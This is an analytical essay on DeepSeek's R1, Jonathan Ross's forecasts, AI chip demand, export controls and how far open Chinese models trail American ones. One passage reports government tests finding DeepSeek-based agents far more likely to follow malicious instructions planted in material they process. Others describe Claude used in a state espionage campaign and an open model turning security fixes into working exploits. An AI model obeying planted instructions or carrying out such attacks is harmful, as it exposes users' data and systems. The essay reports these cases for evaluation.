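AI prices fell, but estimates of how fast vary enormously. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found the price of a given level of performance may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study that found the cost of solving a MATH-500 problem fell about 25-fold a year, but only about threefold for the harder AIME. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models had risen, and that one economist credited the Jevons paradox.

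But spending was already rising quickly before R1. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year. The 62% rise in total revenue in the year to October 2025 is close to that rate. If DeepSeek had made Nvidia's chips much more or much less valuable, the trend should have visibly changed by then. So the figures count against the investors who sold, but they don't show that DeepSeek helped Nvidia.

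A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance falls about threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If efficiency had caused all of that growth, the formula above would require an elasticity of 2, which is higher than even Ross's figure. It is more likely that something else was also raising demand.

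The most obvious explanation for the growth in demand is that the models got better. The price of a fixed level of performance fell, but the best models became more expensive to run, and customers paid the higher cost for capabilities they couldn't have bought in 2024. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI connects that year's surge in demand to programming and to agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

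Efficiency still mattered because it helped the models improve. Agents also use so many tokens that few customers could have afforded them at 2023 prices. Based on the evidence, I think better models did more to cause the growth, though cheaper tokens made much of it possible.

GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, so demand was outrunning supply even though supply was growing very fast. The glut that investors feared in January 2025 had not happened, but the spending may still not pay off, because cloud companies are buying chips for customers they expect to have later. Their capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia is exposed too, since its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter.

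### Nvidia, its rivals and Groq

Emanuel was right that rival chips would spread. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. But so far the market has grown fast enough for Nvidia to keep its margins.

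Ross expected demand for chips to keep growing. The topics for his next long interview, 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025), included why OpenAI and Anthropic would have to build their own chips, why the big cloud companies "Have to Keep Spending Recklessly on AI", and whether Nvidia would reach a $10 trillion valuation. Groq was then valued at nearly $7 billion.

Three months later, in December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire Ross and most of his team. This counts against Ross's claim that Nvidia benefits when start-ups take over inference work. If that work were so unattractive, Nvidia would have had little reason to pay almost three times Groq's recent valuation for a way to do it better. The deal fits Ross's broader view that inference would be very important, and Emanuel's description of Groq as a threat, although it also shows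 how Nvidia could use its profits to deal with such a threat.

By May 2026 Ross was chief software architect at Nvidia, his former competitor, and so had a direct interest in the company. In *The Inference Revolution* (2026), an interview at an investment conference, he said that investors kept asking what the industry's next bottleneck would be, but that "every time a bottleneck gets big enough, people solve it". The interviewer, fund manager John Yetimoglu, asked whether that would be true of memory chips, which were in short supply. Ross said it would, because engineers will find ways to need less memory if it stays too expensive. Yetimoglu cited DeepSeek's newer V4 model, saying it had compressed its working memory of a conversation by 90%, and added that people usually responded by invoking the Jevons paradox.

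Ross's example was memory, but his reasoning applies equally to Nvidia's GPUs, which are also scarce and expensive. Emanuel had made much the same argument about them in January 2025, when he wrote that "markets find a way" around a supplier with very high margins.

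## Whether China had caught up

Ross thought investors had misread DeepSeek, but he still found the release alarming, as did others that week. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that circulated before Ross's interview appeared.

### What Ross meant by "Sputnik 2.0"

Ross told 20VC that OpenAI's models were still "a little bit better" than DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek's own test results were roughly consistent with this. R1 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o1 on the AIME mathematics competition (79.8% to 79.2%) but lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%). OpenAI had also announced a stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024 but had not yet released it.

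Ross argued that training on a leader's outputs brings a developer up to the leader's level. If so, copying would produce a small gap, and that gap would be little evidence of whether DeepSeek could take the lead. But R1's mathematical reasoning probably came mostly from reinforcement learning rather than copying. Ross didn't attribute everything to copying either. He praised DeepSeek's engineers and thought America could no longer avoid competing with China.

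Ross saw China's main strengths as its population and its ability to organise people. He also accused its government of using theft to gain an unfair competitive advantage. In a case from his own field, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips, including the TPU line that Ross had started, while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The case supports the general worry about theft but is unrelated to how DeepSeek built R1.

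In response to China's population advantage, Ross argued that chips could act as added workers. If a model can do a person's job, a country can expand its workforce by running more copies of it, and a large population becomes less of an advantage. Ross returned to the idea in September 2025, saying that more compute and better AI would add labour to the economy, something that "has never happened in the history of the economy before" (20VC's *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025)).

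This helps America only if it can run many more of these workers than China can. Ross's argument therefore depends heavily on who gets the chips, which the export controls were meant to decide.

### Had the export controls failed?

On 29 January 2025, the day 20VC published Ross's interview, two other pieces gave opposite answers to this question.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls had backfired. American companies could solve problems by buying more hardware, so they had little reason to use it carefully. Chinese engineers couldn't, so they had to find more efficient methods. China would eventually make its own advanced chips and have both the chips and the better methods. The piece concluded that America should try to advance faster than China through investment and lighter regulation instead of trying to slow China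 down.

This is partly true. DeepSeek's work on overlapping computation with communication mattered more because of the H800's slow links. But most of V3's savings would have been useful on any chip, and American labs were also looking for them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese technology publication in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

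The opposite case came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called V3 "an expected point" on a curve of falling costs. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Better methods reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality by about four times a year.
- V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, so a model of their quality should by then have cost three or four times less to train.
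- V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he generously counted as another factor of two.
- A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than they did, without any breakthrough.

Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we take that to mean $30 million, V3's $5.6 million is a bit less than a fifth of that, which is within the trend. Epoch AI's estimate that V3 needed about a tenth of the compute of comparable models would put it slightly ahead of the trend. Either way, Amodei seems right that the cost was not a sharp break. He did think it was new and important that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected reduction in cost.

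He then argued that efficiency makes chips more valuable, since labs spend what they save on smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. Smugglers might move that many, but he doubted they could move millions. So the export controls could still determine whether China had such systems at the same time as America, even though they hadn't prevented V3.

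Amodei had an obvious interest, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and sells access to closed models. But his argument accounts better for the timing, since the United States didn't ban sales of the H800 to China until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the early rules were weak, but is poor evidence about the stricter ones that followed.

Later evidence has supported him less well. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, as part of "a remarkable closing of the gap" despite the controls. In May, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), K3 arrived ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measure things other than cyber capabilities, so K3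 didn't refute his estimate. Still, if chips matter as much as he thought, one would expect the American lead to have grown by now, and it hasn't clearly done so. Settling the matter would require knowing how far China would have got with unlimited chips, which nobody can observe.

### Renting the chips instead

Ross took a position between the two. He thought the controls were useful but easy to get round, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could rent one in the cloud. The controls apply to exports, and a chip isn't exported to China when a customer there uses it remotely in a data centre in Malaysia or Texas. Brookings pointed to the same weakness and to a strong black market.

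This doesn't explain V3, since DeepSeek mostly ran its own machines. It matters more for later models, which need more compute. In its last days the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could import, and so limited the supply of offshore data centres. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. That November, Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* called the controls "far from watertight", because smugglers brought some banned chips into China and Chinese companies obtained others in third countries.

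In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls their shipment. The bill still needed Senate approval, so the gap Ross had described a year earlier remained open.

### The app and the weights

Ross worried that DeepSeek would pass its users' data to the Chinese state, a risk that depends entirely on where the model runs. He also worried that DeepSeek's models would give censored answers and that AI would automate cyberattacks.

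DeepSeek's app sends each question to the company, which stated in its privacy policy that it stored data in China. In a later interview, Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, Ross said Chinese companies cannot refuse if the Communist Party asks for data. He advised people to assume that anything they typed into DeepSeek's service went straight to the Party. If someone else runs DeepSeek's weights, the questions go to that host instead. A company can also run the weights on its own servers, which Chatham House counts among the main attractions of Chinese models. Ross's advice was good, though it also benefited Groq, which hosted a DeepSeek-derived model.

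Moving the model to other servers doesn't remove what it learned in training. Ross was less troubled by refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square than by the possibility of deliberate bias, such as a model that steered voters towards Beijing's preferred candidate. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested for a milder problem. It ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested.

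Because R1 is open, users can partly remedy its biases. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But retraining works only for a bias that somebody has noticed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Without that account, outsiders have to find a hidden bias by asking the model questions that reveal it.

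CAISI also found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. A company that self-hosts DeepSeek for privacy could therefore still lose its data through such instructions.

Ross was right about automated cyberattacks, although the clearest early case didn't involve a Chinese model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could ban the accounts, but nobody can cut off access to a model whose weights have been downloaded, and open models have since become capable enough for this to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese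 model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so a model that can write the attack quickly leaves users exposed until they get the update.

### Does open always win?

Ross advised OpenAI to release its models, saying "Open always wins". He repeated the claim to Masters of Scale, arguing that DeepSeek had ended any doubt that models were commodities. As far as he knew, nobody was still seriously considering a company based purely on the quality of its model.

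OpenAI took some of this advice. Two days after the podcast, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, came close to OpenAI's o4-mini on reasoning tests and could run on a single data-centre GPU. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, its best model, and kept it closed.

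That division has mostly lasted. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models are closed and the next four are open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the scores come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

Open models have gained ground where price matters most. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive", and Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also expects open models to take over repetitive automation. But it suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, most of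 which developers who release their weights never see.

So "always" has been wrong so far. Customers have paid Anthropic and OpenAI enormous sums for models that are only months ahead of free ones. Ross seems to have moved towards this view. In a September 2025 interview he called both companies "highly undervalued", which is hard to reconcile with models being commodities unless the companies' value lies elsewhere, for instance in their brands and access to compute. His advice had also become more modest. According to a Chinese-language summary of the interview, *#16 TPU 之父、Groq 創辦人 Jonathan Ross 的 AI 預言*, he suggested that labs like Anthropic release their previous generation of models to compete with the Chinese ones.

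### How far behind?

Most regular measurements compare open models with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this is a decent but imperfect proxy for comparing China with the United States.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long open models take to match closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models took to reach scores closed models had already reached. Mozilla uses data from the evaluation group METR to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete.

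| Source | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 and American models | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed, combined index | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open and closed, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Open and closed, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
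| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo (American, open) | 177 days |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the most informative part of the table. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, sometimes unintentionally, and so score better than they would on real work. If open developers do this more than closed labs do, the true lag is closer to eight months than four. The lag also looks short just after a strong open release and grows again when the closed labs release their next models.

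A lag of a few months can also mean a sizeable difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a closed model can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then gives closed models an advantage of:

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can finish half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open model can finish half of those that take about 7 hours.

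It isn't clear that the gap has narrowed since Ross spoke. SemiAnalysis gives V3 a composite score of 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, and this fits Amodei's estimate. Epoch AI's newer estimate of the average lag is slightly longer than its previous one of three months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which would mean that Ross was reacting when open models were closest to catching up. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months and describes it as surprisingly stable given how much less money the open labs have.

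Direct comparisons of the two countries' models also found America ahead. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI's tests in September 2025 found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants America to win, but its result is consistent with the others.

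### Why Ross thought China was behind

By late September 2025 Ross was more confident about the American lead. According to 20VC (2025), the agenda for his third long interview that year included China's lag in AI and the higher cost of running DeepSeek's models. He thought Chinese models could cost many times more to run than American ones, even if they were cheap to train, according to the Chinese-language summary.

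Whether this is true depends on the comparison. In early 2025, V3 cost about 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, but only about a ninth as much as the full GPT-4o, which was much closer to V3 in quality. Ross's claim is stronger for gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5 billion parameters for each token, while V3 and R1 use 37 billion, so it needs roughly a seventh of the computation. CAISI found a smaller difference in the prices customers paid, with GPT-5-mini costing 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. So Ross had a point about the best small American models, but "many times" is too strong as a general claim.

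He also distinguished China's "home game", supplying AI within its own borders, from its "away game", supplying it to other countries. He thought China might be only months or a year behind at home, but was two or three years behind abroad, because better chips are a decisive advantage there. Groq was itself selling this service abroad and had a $1.5 billion deal with Saudi Arabia. But he overlooked that anyone can run an open Chinese model on American chips, as Groq's own business had shown, so China can export its models without exporting hardware. China was doing rather well at this by July 2026, when Fortune reported that even large American companies were quietly using Chinese models to save money.

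Epoch AI found that Chinese chips were catching up in computing power. In 2018, the best Western chip had about ten times the computing power of the best Chinese chip, but Nvidia's B200 had only three times that of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Ross said that "the countries that control compute will control AI", and that compute requires energy (Founderboat's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025)). China looks strong by that standard. According to OpenAI, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year, while the United States added 51. King's College London gives reasons to discount this advantage: Chinese chips are slower and use more power for the same work, electricity is a tiny part of American AI companies' spending, and those companies can also build in allied countries with plenty of energy, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

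Ross was gloomiest about Europe, which he thought was concentrating on regulation when it needed power stations and data centres. He warned that without them it would become "a tourist economy" that people visited for its old buildings. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition, because China has both a protected home market and enormous production capacity. That gives Americans a reason to care about Europe's weakness. Ross hoped that chips would make up for China's larger population, but this would also require factories to make the chips, electricity to run them and customers for what they produce.
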